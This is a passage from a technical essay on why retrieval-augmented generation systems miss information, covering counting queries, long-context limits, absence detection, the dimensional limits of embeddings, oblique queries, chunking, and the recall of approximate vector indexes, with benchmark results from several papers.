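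Counting claims doesn't test whether they are true, and none of these tests required an exact number. A summary of the service reports might well mention that leaking seals are a common problem, but probably not the figure 240. Zhu and colleagues describe a different graph-based system that was asked how many papers apply to the legal domain. It missed relevant passages because the legal domain wasn't among the categories used to build its graph.

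Morrissey tries to lose less information by delaying the summarising. In ReadingMachine, a language model extracts every claim relevant to a set of research questions. The software later checks whether each claim appears in the final themes and restores any that are missing. A run on 152 documents about industrial policy produced over 17,500 claims. Morrissey hasn't yet compared the results with those of other methods. Someone also has to choose the research questions before the reading starts, so the approach shares the fault table's limitation.

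### Counts from the search tool

A search tool could report the total number of matching passages along with the best ten. If a keyword search for "leaking seal" returned "240 matches, showing 10", the model would have a number that depends on the whole collection. After the deletion, that number would drop to 140, so the two prompts would differ.

However, the figure counts passages that contain certain words, which isn't quite what the manager wanted to know. It would leave out a report that says "water coming past the gasket" and include one that says "no sign of a leaking seal". With vector search, every passage has some similarity to the question, so someone also has to choose a cut-off before counting.

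An exact count needs a labelled record for each report, with the type of fault in its own field. A database can then count the records, and the model only has to write the query and report the result. Lu and colleagues produced the answers for CorpusQA in essentially this way. Zhu and colleagues point out that building such records from free text is expensive, that the quality is often low, and that the fields are fixed in advance. The cost may be worth it for a question the company asks every month.

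### The whole collection in the prompt

If the entire collection is in the prompt, the retriever can't leave anything out. Anthropic recommends this for collections under 200,000 tokens, and some models now accept much longer prompts. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.5's capacity as 1.05 million tokens. The example company's collection is still about 29 times that size.

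Hamilton and colleagues compared the two approaches on 162 safety questions about three factory machines: a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. Experts had checked the reference answers. Two of OpenAI's smaller models answered the questions, and GPT-5 Pro graded their responses.

| Percentage correct | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| All three manuals in the prompt | 75.9 | 70.4 |
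| Embedding search | 67.3 | 63.6 |
| Keyword search | 62.4 | 59.3 |

Including all the manuals improved accuracy by seven to nine points over embedding search, but each question used 26 times as many tokens. The difference would be far greater for the example company. At GPT-5.4 mini's list price of $0.75 per million input tokens, reading ten passages costs about a fifth of a cent. Reading all 30 million tokens would cost $22.50 per question, if the model could accept that many.

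About a quarter of the mini model's answers were still wrong with every manual in the prompt, so having the text there doesn't guarantee that the model will use it properly. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that leading models' nearly perfect results at finding one planted sentence in a very long text give the false impression that long prompts are a solved problem. Combining information from many places is harder. *Oolong* (2025) tests this by having a model classify and tally long lists of short texts. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% on inputs of 8,000 tokens to 62.4% on inputs of 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. Newer models may do better, but in October 2026 *Trained Agentic Context Management* still reported that the leading models had not saturated Oolong's synthetic tests.

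Part of the difficulty comes from how models weigh the text in their prompts. At each step, a model scores every earlier token and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. Suppose, as a simplification, that the one relevant document gets 1,000 times the weight of any other. In a prompt with 500 documents, its share is 1,000 / 1,499, or 67%. With 10,000 documents, the same document's share for the same question is 1,000 / 10,999, or 9%.

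Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, using a small model trained to name the relevant document in its prompt. On questions from MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time when the prompt held 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but 0.2% of the time when it held 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

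The researchers then increased the differences between the model's scores as the number of documents grew, and let some layers attend to only a selection of documents. Accuracy at the largest size rose to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.2% of an embedding-based retriever built from the same model. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had filled the collection with near misses. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and had trained on 256 documents at a time, so its accuracy collapsed much more than a large commercial model's would. The fix works partly by ignoring most of the documents, as a retriever does.

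### Training on the collection

Fine-tuning could put some information about the collection into the model's weights. In the textbook experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained Mistral on thousands of questions about the books, each paired with the section that answered it. This made the model better at locating information in the books. It picked the right section 76.9% of the time from the question alone and 82.6% when the prompt also included the table of contents.

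But the weights don't change when the collection does. If the company deletes 100 reports after training, the model still has whatever it learned from all 240, and it can't detect the deletion. The two-collections argument therefore also applies to last month's collection and today's. The textbook experiment also didn't test whether the model could count or recognise that a book didn't cover a topic. The researchers had generated the questions from the text, so every question had a right section.

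### The librarian's catalogue

Being aware of a collection can't require reading all of it. A librarian hasn't read every book in her library, but nobody would call her unaware of it. People can't read all of a large collection anyway. When Lu and colleagues gave a human expert 12 CorpusQA questions at each collection size, the expert got 75% right at 128,000 tokens and 50% at a million. At 4 million, the expert couldn't answer any within the limit of 90 minutes per question.

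The librarian's awareness comes from having a catalogue, knowing roughly how many books there are and which subjects the library doesn't collect, and knowing which shelves she has checked. If a visitor asks how many of the books mention leeches, she will probably say that she would have to look. The base model in a standard system hasn't read the collection and has no catalogue or record of what the search covered. A list of titles, a count of matches, or the ability to search again (which search agents have) would put it closer to her position.

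A librarian would also know that twenty search results with nothing about leeches don't prove that the library has nothing on them, whereas a complete index with no entry for leeches might. Models often fail to make this distinction.

### Noticing what is missing

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state the condition for concluding that something isn't there. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. A "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and

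S(q) ⊆ S(E)

When no retrieved record matches, the right answer is "no" only if the records cover everything the question asks about. Otherwise it is "unknown". Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the retrieved titles contains that phrase. The answer is "no" if those titles are the official index of the whole conference. It is "unknown" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track only.

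The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in the list's coverage. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Without guidance, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 12% and 28%.

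The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. Even with the rule and the reasoning, they recognised at most 22% of these cases. In a similar test with real titles from conference proceedings, Haiku was right about every complete index but only 28% of the incomplete lists. A set of retrieved passages is usually an incomplete list that isn't labelled as one.

When the text included an explicit statement of its coverage, the same instructions led the three models to get both members of a pair right 95% to 100% of the time. A developer could therefore help the model considerably by adding a line to the prompt such as "These are the 10 highest-ranked of 100,000 passages." This would add only about a dozen tokens and give the model some information about how much the system has examined. The model still wouldn't know what the other passages contain, but it would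 have a reason not to assume that information missing from the prompt is also missing from the collection.

Models can also miss gaps when they have all the information needed to find them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing, a task that a simple program could solve perfectly. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

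The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. On the software changes, no model scored above 40. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the software changes.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, since a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the other two models they tried also improved. The result fits their explanation, though the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

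These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may find deleted lines more easily. But the problem is harder for a retrieval-augmented system, which has no original to compare with its ten passages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a similar case, in which a model checks AI-written clinical notes for omissions without a reference copy. In one example, a model that judged the note as a whole passed it despite a missing fact, while a procedure that checked for one fact at a time found the omission. That procedure needs a list of facts to look for. For the pump company, the list could be the faults that every service report should cover, and someone who knows pumps would have to write it.

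## What embedding models can and cannot match

The embedding model may compute a passage's vector years before anyone asks about it, so that single vector has to match every question the passage might answer.

### What training counts as similar

Developers train most embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives the usual training objective. For a question q, a matching passage c⁺ and a set of other passages c⁻, training tries to make this quantity small:

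L = −log [ exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the inner product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Nearly all current embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so their inner product equals their cosine similarity. The constant τ sets how much small differences in score matter. With τ at 0.05, if the match scores 0.8 and the only wrong passage scores 0.6, the loss is about 0.02. If both score 0.8, the loss is 0.69, and training moves the match closer to the question and the wrong passage further away. Researchers call this loss InfoNCE.

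The model learns whatever best separates matches from non-matches in its training data, and a shared topic is often enough for that. Nothing in the formula refers to answering a question. Suppose the example company's newsletter reported that many staff had asked about taking vacation in half days and promised to publish the rules soon. The policy says "Minimum unit of annual leave: four hours". The newsletter resembles the employee's question more closely, but only the policy answers it.

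A passage's vector also blends everything the passage contains. If a page about payroll has a single sentence on half days, its vector will mostly represent payroll. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* points out that a high score can reflect overall relatedness but not the one detail that matters.

### Six documents and fifteen pairs

Even a perfectly trained model has to represent each document as a vector with a limited number of dimensions, the numbers that make up the vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked which sets of documents such vectors can return. They represent a search task as a relevance matrix, which has a row for each query and a column for each document, with a 1 where the document is relevant to the query and a 0 where it isn't.

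Six documents form 15 possible pairs. If each pair is the right answer to one query, the matrix has 15 rows. The vectors succeed if each query's two documents score higher than the other four.

With one dimension, each document's embedding is a single number, and its score is that number times the query's number. A positive query ranks the documents from largest to smallest, and a negative query reverses the order. So only 2 of the 15 pairs can take the top two places, the documents with the two largest numbers and those with the two smallest.

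Six documents in two dimensions can be spaced evenly around a circle, at the even hours of a clock face. A query is a direction, and the documents nearest to that direction score highest. The top two are always neighbours, so only 6 of the 15 pairs can be the top two. For example, no query can return the documents at 12 and 6 o'clock as its top two. A query pointing to 3 o'clock gives both of them a score of 0, but gives the documents at 2 and 4 o'clock 0.87.

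In three dimensions, placing six documents at the corners of an octahedron lets 12 of the 15 pairs be the top two results, but not the three pairs at opposite corners. No arrangement of equal-length vectors allows all 15, because two documents can be the top two only if an edge joins them. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) cites a classical result that no solid with five or more corners has an edge between every two of them.

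Four dimensions are enough for all 15 pairs. Each document can be placed on two clock faces, each of which takes two dimensions, with its angle from 12 o'clock doubled on the second face. The documents at 12 and 6 o'clock on the first face both land at 12 on the second, so a query that uses only the second face ranks them above the other four. Queries for other pairs combine the two faces.

Mathematicians measure this with the sign rank. If each 1 in the relevance matrix is replaced with a plus and each 0 with a minus, the sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which vectors can give a positive score for every plus and a negative score for every minus. Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to rank all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones is either the sign rank or one less. A model with fewer dimensions than that can't return some of the required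 sets, however it is trained.

The first version of their paper, in August 2025, relied on this result. But when the matrix contains every possible set of k documents, its sign rank depends only on k and not on the size of the collection, as the version for the ICLR 2026 conference acknowledges. That version has a new theorem, which also requires a gap in the scores. The lowest-scoring relevant document must beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by at least 2γ. For a collection of n documents, the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

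d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k documents. The proof is about packing. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, or one of them would return the wrong set. A space of d dimensions has room for only so many queries that far apart, and each set needs its own.

The example company's 100,000 passages have about 3 × 10⁴³ possible sets of top ten results. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the formula gives a minimum of 42 dimensions. Even OpenAI's older service, with 256 dimensions, is well above that minimum, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that 42 or 256 would be enough.

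The researchers tested what happens in practice using vectors alone, without any text. They let an optimiser adjust the document and query vectors freely until every pair of documents ranked as the top two results for its query, then kept adding documents until the optimiser failed. It succeeded with up to 10 documents in 4 dimensions and 626 in 45. They fitted a curve to these results and extrapolated to about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. From this, they concluded that even the longest vectors in use couldn't represent every pair of documents on the web.

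### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then expressed the problem in ordinary sentences. Their LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, the smallest number that forms enough pairs (1,035) to give each query a different pair. The other documents are distractions, and a smaller version of the dataset leaves them out.

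The table shows the percentage of correct documents each retriever found. GTE-ModernColBERT stores several vectors per document, and the four models below it store one.

| Retriever | All 50,000 documents, top 100 | Only the 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0 | 33.7 |
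| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Keyword matching nearly solves the task, because a query word such as "apples" appears in the right documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in a single prompt with all 46 documents.

Longer vectors helped. Shortening Gemini's vectors from 3,072 numbers to 64 cut its score on the full dataset from 10.0% to 0.3%. Training matters as well, since Promptriever found about four times as many of the right documents as Qwen3, even though both use vectors of 4,096 numbers. Scores on standard tests predicted LIMIT scores poorly. Qwen3 had the highest average of the six single-vector models on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, but the second-lowest score on LIMIT.

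BM25's advantage depends on matching exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the embedding models.

### Room for every set

In a reply presented at ICML 2026, *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues showed that about 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of up to k documents, however large the collection is. The clock faces illustrate why, because extra documents go into the spaces around the circle and need no new face. Sets of three need a third face, with each document at three times its original angle, and each further increase in set size needs another. So the two faces, which take four dimensions, are enough in principle for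 every pair among a billion documents.

Weller and colleagues' optimiser got only as far as 10 documents in four dimensions. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which each query's vector was the average of its two documents' vectors. This left the optimiser with far less freedom, yet it fitted in more documents, so Weller and colleagues' optimiser must have missed arrangements that exist. In Wang and colleagues' test, the number of documents grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

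The choice of loss also made a large difference. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues used, and with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. With the sigmoid loss, the optimiser needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for this version of the problem, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolation to 250 million documents therefore applies to training with InfoNCE, not to what the vectors can represent.

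However, an arrangement that works in theory may be useless in practice. If the example company's 100,000 passages were spaced evenly around a circle, each could be the top result for some query. But its score would beat its neighbour's by only about two billionths, which is too small a difference for ordinary 32-bit numbers to represent when the scores are close to 1. A slight change in the question's wording would also move the query past thousands of passages.

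More dimensions allow larger gaps, but only up to a limit. Wang and colleagues proved that for vectors of length 1 in a large collection, the gap that every set of k documents can have is at most about 1/√k. If all the documents point at right angles to one another, for example, a query for k of them has to point equally towards each, so each scores 1/√k and the rest score 0. The limit is 0.32 for ten documents and 0.065 for the 240 reports of leaking seals.

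This ceiling also affects Weller and colleagues' figures. They list a minimum of 329 dimensions for returning every possible top 100 from 100,000 documents with a gap of 0.2, but no number of dimensions allows that gap for sets of more than 25 documents.

The two results are compatible because the theorem of Weller and colleagues requires a guaranteed gap, which the 2k-dimension result doesn't provide. Bangachev and colleagues connected them by showing that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the best possible gap. For ten passages out of 100,000, k log(n/k) is 92. The actual requirement is a constant multiple of 92, but the proof doesn't determine the constant. Doubling the collection would raise the 92 by only 7, which helps explain why vectors with about a thousand dimensions work for very large collections.

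Embedding models' vectors are therefore probably long enough for LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on the test queries themselves, vectors of just 32 numbers put 98.4% of the right documents in the top ten. When they trained it on similar queries about other likes, no version got above 2.8%. The short vectors could hold the answers, but the model hadn't learned a general way to combine dozens of unrelated likes so that each could still be found.

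So the company shouldn't expect longer vectors alone to fix a bad search. A better-trained model, or one that keeps more than one vector per passage, is more promising. The company also doesn't need to be able to return all 3 × 10⁴³ top tens, since nobody will ever ask for most of them. But Weller and colleagues point out that queries with several conditions, such as one for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand, can make almost any set of documents the right answer. Such queries are becoming more common as people give retrievers detailed instructions and search agents write their own queries.

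### When the words don't match

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each word of a query or passage contributes to an embedding model's similarity score, by replacing the words with a neutral placeholder and gradually restoring them. The results suggest that embedding models, too, choose documents largely because they share keywords with the query.

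The finding comes from tests of only two fairly small retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, on a few hundred questions. One of the datasets was PopQA, where the right passage almost has to contain the name in the question. The finding may therefore not hold for larger models or other kinds of questions. Models that rely on shared words could still do very badly on LIMIT, where the shared word was all they needed, because a shared word can raise a document's score without deciding the ranking, especially when the document's vector also has to represent dozens of other items.

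The BRIGHT benchmark tests retrievers on questions where shared words and topics aren't enough to identify the right passage. *QReason* (2026) describes it as 1,384 real queries from fields including economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. Many of the queries are posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) says that the right passages for these posts come from web pages that good answers linked to. For the wrong passages, annotators used Google to find pages on the same topic that don't meet the need. In the example company, a similar query might come from an engineer who describes a pump that rattles at high speed but doesn't use the word "cavitation", the subject of the relevant page.

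Results on BRIGHT use nDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer the relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results. A perfect ranking scores 100. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists published scores of 14.5 for BM25 and, for two embedding models designed for this kind of search, 24.4 for ReasonIR-8B and 25.5 for RaDeR. All three searched with the original question and no reranker, so complete systems may do better.

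### Documents that imply the answer

BRIGHT is hard partly because it can be difficult to tell whether a document is relevant even after reading it. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) designed *OBLIQ-Bench* around searches where the right document is easy to recognise but hard to find. They call these queries oblique because the documents show the property being searched for without stating it. For example, an analyst might want tweets that mock people for treating a distant war as entertainment, when none of the tweets directly says that this is what it is mocking.

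The benchmark has five tasks:

- find tweets that imply a given opinion about a conflict
- find chatbot conversations that show a particular kind of failure
- find mathematics problems that need the same style of proof
- find other writing by the author of a text, on different subjects
- find one passage in the transcripts of US congressional hearings from a vague recollection of it

For the first three, a language model read each document in advance and noted the hidden property. The researchers grouped documents with similar notes, and a model then wrote a query for each group, avoiding the documents' vocabulary.

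The table gives nDCG@10 on the same 0-to-100 scale. The agent is GPT-5.2, which searched four times with Gemini Embedding 2 and read the results after each search. For the last column, GPT-5.2 ranked a pool of several hundred candidates, to which the researchers had added any relevant documents the retrievers missed.

| Task | BM25 | Gemini Embedding 2 | GPT-5.2 agent | GPT-5.2 with the right documents in the pool |
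|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.2 | 13.5 | 22.6 | 47.8 |
| Chatbot failures | 0.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 43.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.4 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| Writing style | 7.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 | 51.5 |
| Congress | 0.0 | 5.9 | 18.3 | 91.3 |

The Congress results are the most convincing, because each query has one known right passage among 213,650. GPT-5.2 nearly always recognised it, but Gemini Embedding 2 placed it in the top 100 for only 12.6% of the queries. A reranker given those 100 passages couldn't be right more often than that. The tweet and chatbot results are slightly less certain, because GPT-5 helped decide which documents were relevant, and GPT-5.2, a closely related model, may tend to agree with it. But in the writing task, the right answers depend only on authorship, and the gap is also large.

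The agent did better where it could rephrase the target in several ways, as with the tweets and the hearings. In the writing task, it did worse than a single search with the original text. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that turning prose into search terms preserves its topic but not its style.

Most of a company's questions ask for something a passage states directly, such as the rule on half days. But a manager might ask for service reports that suggest the customer is losing patience or the technician was guessing at the cause. A language model could judge either by reading a report, but the retriever would probably miss most of the relevant reports.

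### Several vectors per passage

Multi-vector models, also called late-interaction models, avoid squeezing a whole passage into one vector. As Hugging Face's *Training and Finetuning Multi-Vector Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* explains, they keep a small vector for every token. Each token of the query is matched to the passage token it most resembles, and the model adds up the resulting scores:

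S(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and pⱼ that of the j-th passage token. On LIMIT, the query token "apples" can match "apples" in a document directly, whatever else the document says the person likes. This is probably why GTE-ModernColBERT found nearly three times as many right documents as the best single-vector model.

There is also a theoretical case for multivector models. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for certain relevance matrices, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially. But about 2k dimensions are enough when no query has more than k relevant documents, so some queries in those matrices must have enormous numbers of relevant documents. The proof therefore has little bearing on a search for one document, such as a leave policy.

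The main drawback of multi-vector models is the storage they need. The example company would have to keep 30 million small vectors, one per token, instead of 100,000 larger ones. Multi-vector models also don't work well for every kind of search. In OBLIQ-Bench, LateOn, a model with only 149 million parameters, beat every single-vector model on the Congress task with a score of 8.3, but it scored 1.0 on the tweets. It often returned tweets that stated the opinion openly, although the query was for ones that only implied it.

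### Keywords, training and descriptions

BM25 can be seen as representing each document with a very long vector that has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. Weller and colleagues credit this length for BM25's success on LIMIT. Adding keyword search to embedding search therefore helps with exact terms such as error codes, but it can't recover a document that neither search finds. Both methods missed most of the documents relevant to the oblique queries.

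Better training can improve retrieval a lot without changing the one-vector design. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter single-vector model trained on artificial oblique queries. It scored 28.1 on the Congress task, compared with 5.9 for Gemini Embedding 2 and 18.3 for the agent. On writing style it scored 21.1, compared with Gemini's 16.4. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that current embedding models are limited more by what they have learned than by the geometry of their vectors. Still, 28.1 is far below the 91.3 that GPT-5.2 reached when the right passage was in its pool.

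Another option is to have a language model describe each document before anyone searches, and to embed the descriptions. For the example company, a description could label a report about "water coming past the gasket" as a leaking seal. Tchuindjo and colleagues tried this on the mathematics task, using Claude Opus 5.5 to write the descriptions. With one of the Qwen3 embedding models, the descriptions raised the score from 9.8 to 13.8. Descriptions written to capture the style of proof raised it to 27.6, but that figure is an upper limit because the researchers had also used those descriptions to help determine the test's right answers. Still, it suggests that the company would gain much more if it knew in advance which properties people would search for.

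## What chunking, indexing and ranking leave out

Even if the example company's embedding model would match the question about half days to the right rule, the rule may never reach the prompt. The program that splits documents may have divided the rule between two passages or separated it from its heading. The vector store may hold an old version of the policy, or a filter may exclude the file. Approximate search may skip the passage. The retriever may also rank the passage eleventh when it passes on only the top ten.

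### Where a document is cut

The leave policy might have a section headed "Warehouse staff" that includes the sentence "A half day counts as three hours." If a new passage begins at that sentence, nothing in the passage limits the rule to the warehouse. The retriever may return it for an office worker's question, and the base model could then wrongly apply the rule to her. Chunking can also separate a rule from an exception in the next paragraph.

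Overlapping passages help when a cut falls in the middle of a sentence or paragraph, but not when the relevant heading is two pages earlier. A common remedy is to attach the heading to every passage. The system in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) had 27.5 million Wikipedia passages and added the article's title and subsection names to each passage it put in a prompt. This shows the base model what the passage is about but comes too late to help the search. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, also gave the headings, authors and date to the reranker, so they could affect which passages reached the prompt.

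Where a document is split can also affect the search. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that embedding-based retrievers favour short passages and information near the beginning, so a rule at the end of a long passage may be harder to find.

*How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) tested several methods of splitting code, each with four retrievers and four base models. On one benchmark, the share of exactly correct completions was 3.4 to 6.5 percentage points higher with the best method than with the worst, depending on the retriever. Switching retrievers changed the result by at most 1.1 points. The splitting methods ranked in the same order for every retriever and base model.

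Chunking may not matter more than the retriever in general. On Natural Questions, the score fell 12 points when Lewis and colleagues switched to BM25. Results on code may also not carry over to prose, which lacks functions and similar units. *Breaking It Down* (2025) tested chunking on text, keeping the retriever and base model the same. Its two splitters, trained on material from the subject area, produced passages of varying length that averaged 471 tokens. These led to better retrieval and answers than fixed-size passages, though the researchers were testing their own splitters.

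The best passage size also depends on the other settings. Zhang and colleagues found that passing on more passages improved answers with some combinations of passage size and vector compression and made them worse with others. The company would have to test its splitter together with the rest of its system.

### Old copies and filters

People often add, edit and withdraw documents, but the vector store doesn't change until a program processes the new files. If the company shortens its half day on Monday and updates the store on Sunday, the system may give the old figure for six days.

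Common quality checks wouldn't catch this, because the answer agrees with the passage in the prompt. *Re:CAP* (2026) criticizes RAGAS and ARES, two widely used evaluation tools, because they can't detect what the retriever failed to return. They score whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved text and whether that text is relevant.

A filter removes passages from the search however well they match the question. Filters are necessary for permissions, but they depend on accurate metadata. If the HR department limits searches to documents dated 2026, an employee's search will miss a leave policy that dates from 2024 and is still in force, just as if the policy had been deleted. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, describe an index that can mark filtered-out vectors in the same way as deleted ones.

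### How approximate search works

With 100,000 passages, the example company may not need approximate search. Dallaire's collection had up to a million passages, and an exact search took a median of 48 milliseconds, compared with 35 for an approximate one. The delay from exact search becomes serious in larger collections. Quinn, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that exact search through 50 gigabytes of vectors on an ordinary server processor could take 97% of the total answer time.

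An inverted file index, or IVF, saves time by sorting the vectors into groups in advance. The search compares the question with the centre of each group and then scans only the closest groups. If the company's passages were sorted into 400 groups of 250, a search that scanned eight groups would make 2,400 comparisons instead of 100,000. It would miss the half-day rule if the rule's vector lay near the edge of a ninth group. Raising nprobe, the number of groups scanned, finds more of the true neighbours but takes longer.

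The other main type is a graph. HNSW, short for Hierarchical Navigable Small World, links each vector to a number of nearby ones, often 64. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LEANN*, describe how such a search proceeds:

1. It starts at an entry point and measures how far the linked vectors are from the question.
2. It moves to the closest vector it hasn't explored yet and measures the distances to that vector's neighbours.
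3. It keeps a list of the best vectors found so far.
4. It stops when the closest unexplored vector is further from the question than everything on the list.

HNSW also has upper layers with fewer vectors and longer links, which let the search cross the collection quickly before it searches one area closely. The search can stop too early if the path to the right passage leads through vectors that are further from the query. Raising the efSearch setting lengthens the list of candidates, so the search explores more before it stops.

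Stores can also compress the vectors to save memory. A vector of 1,024 numbers usually takes 4,096 bytes, and storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces this to 1,024 bytes. Product quantization goes further by cutting each vector into sections and replacing each section with the closest entry from a small codebook. In LEANN, this reduced 200 gigabytes of vectors to 2. But two passages with slightly different vectors can end up with the same compressed version, which makes it impossible to rank one as closer to the query using the compressed vectors alone. Many systems therefore use the compressed vectors to make a shortlist and the full vectors to rank it.

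### Index recall and retrieval recall

Vendors and researchers usually measure the accuracy of an approximate index by its index recall:

index recall = (true nearest k that the index returned) / k

The "true nearest" vectors are the ones an exact search would return, whether or not their passages answer the question. Retrieval recall is the share of relevant passages that the retriever returns, so it also depends on how well the embedding model ranks those passages.

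Suppose a system retrieves ten results for each of 100 questions. An exact search would return 1,000 results, and the approximate index returns 990 of them, so its index recall is 99%. If each question has two relevant passages and the embedding model ranks half of these 200 passages below tenth place, even the exact search would return only 100 of them. The approximate search would return about 99, for a retrieval recall of about 50%. A perfect index would add about one relevant passage, compared with the about 100 that perfect ranking could add.

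Dallaire's test shows a similar gap in a working system. It used 50 real questions, mostly in French, about a collection of scientific papers. A GPT-5 model graded candidate passages from 1 to 5. The score was the number of passages graded 4 or 5 in the top ten results, divided by the most that could have appeared there. Exact search, which has 100% index recall by definition, scored only 59.2%.

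### Do index errors change the answers?

In December 2024, Quinn and colleagues reported much lower accuracy with HNSW than with exact search. They tested two HNSW settings on Wikipedia, using an older question-answering model and two versions of Llama 3. Accuracy was 23% to 53% lower with one retrieved document and 14% to 45% lower with sixteen.

These losses are probably not typical. The more thorough HNSW setting supposedly lost more accuracy than the faster one in every comparison, when it should have lost less. The researchers were also presenting hardware to speed up exact search, so they had an interest in showing that it was needed.

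In Dallaire's November 2025 test, which scored the retrieved passages rather than the answers, HNSW with full-precision vectors scored the same as exact search at ten results. Dallaire also reports no measurable loss at 20 results, but the table gives 59.4% for HNSW and 63.6% for exact search, so only the result at ten is clear. Using 8-bit vectors lowered the quality scores by about 8% to 18% and made the search less than a millisecond faster.

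*REIS* (2025) cites studies in which compressing each number in an embedding to a single bit had only a small effect on index recall when the system then rescored the shortlist with little extra computation.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, deliberately introduced search errors to test how they affect answers. They replaced up to six of the ten nearest passages with the next-nearest ones, which lowered index recall from 100% to as low as 40%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, then answered the questions. A language model graded the answers, and the grades varied by less than 1% on the three question sets with human-written reference answers.

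Many passages are almost equally close to the question, so those an index returns in place of the closest ones are often about as useful. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis therefore propose judging an index by how close its results are to the question instead of whether they are exactly the right ones. Loh and Lee point out that an index could miss the best match and still look accurate by this kind of measure. In one collection of image data, the hundredth-nearest item was at most 10% further away than the nearest for 92% of queries.

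The June 2026 test was also easy. The collections had fewer than 80,000 passages, and every replacement came from just below the top ten, whereas a real index can miss a whole region. The small model's answers to two of the question sets received average grades of about 9 out of 10, so the grading may have been too lenient to detect small losses. And when only one passage has the answer, as when the leave rule appears once in the company's collection, the eleventh-nearest passage won't replace it.

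### When the average hides bad searches

An index with an average recall of 99% can still miss more passages for some questions than for others. Loh and Lee tuned several kinds of index to that average, then checked individual queries. When the queries resembled the stored data and the search returned 100 results, 5% to 19% of queries had recall below 99%.

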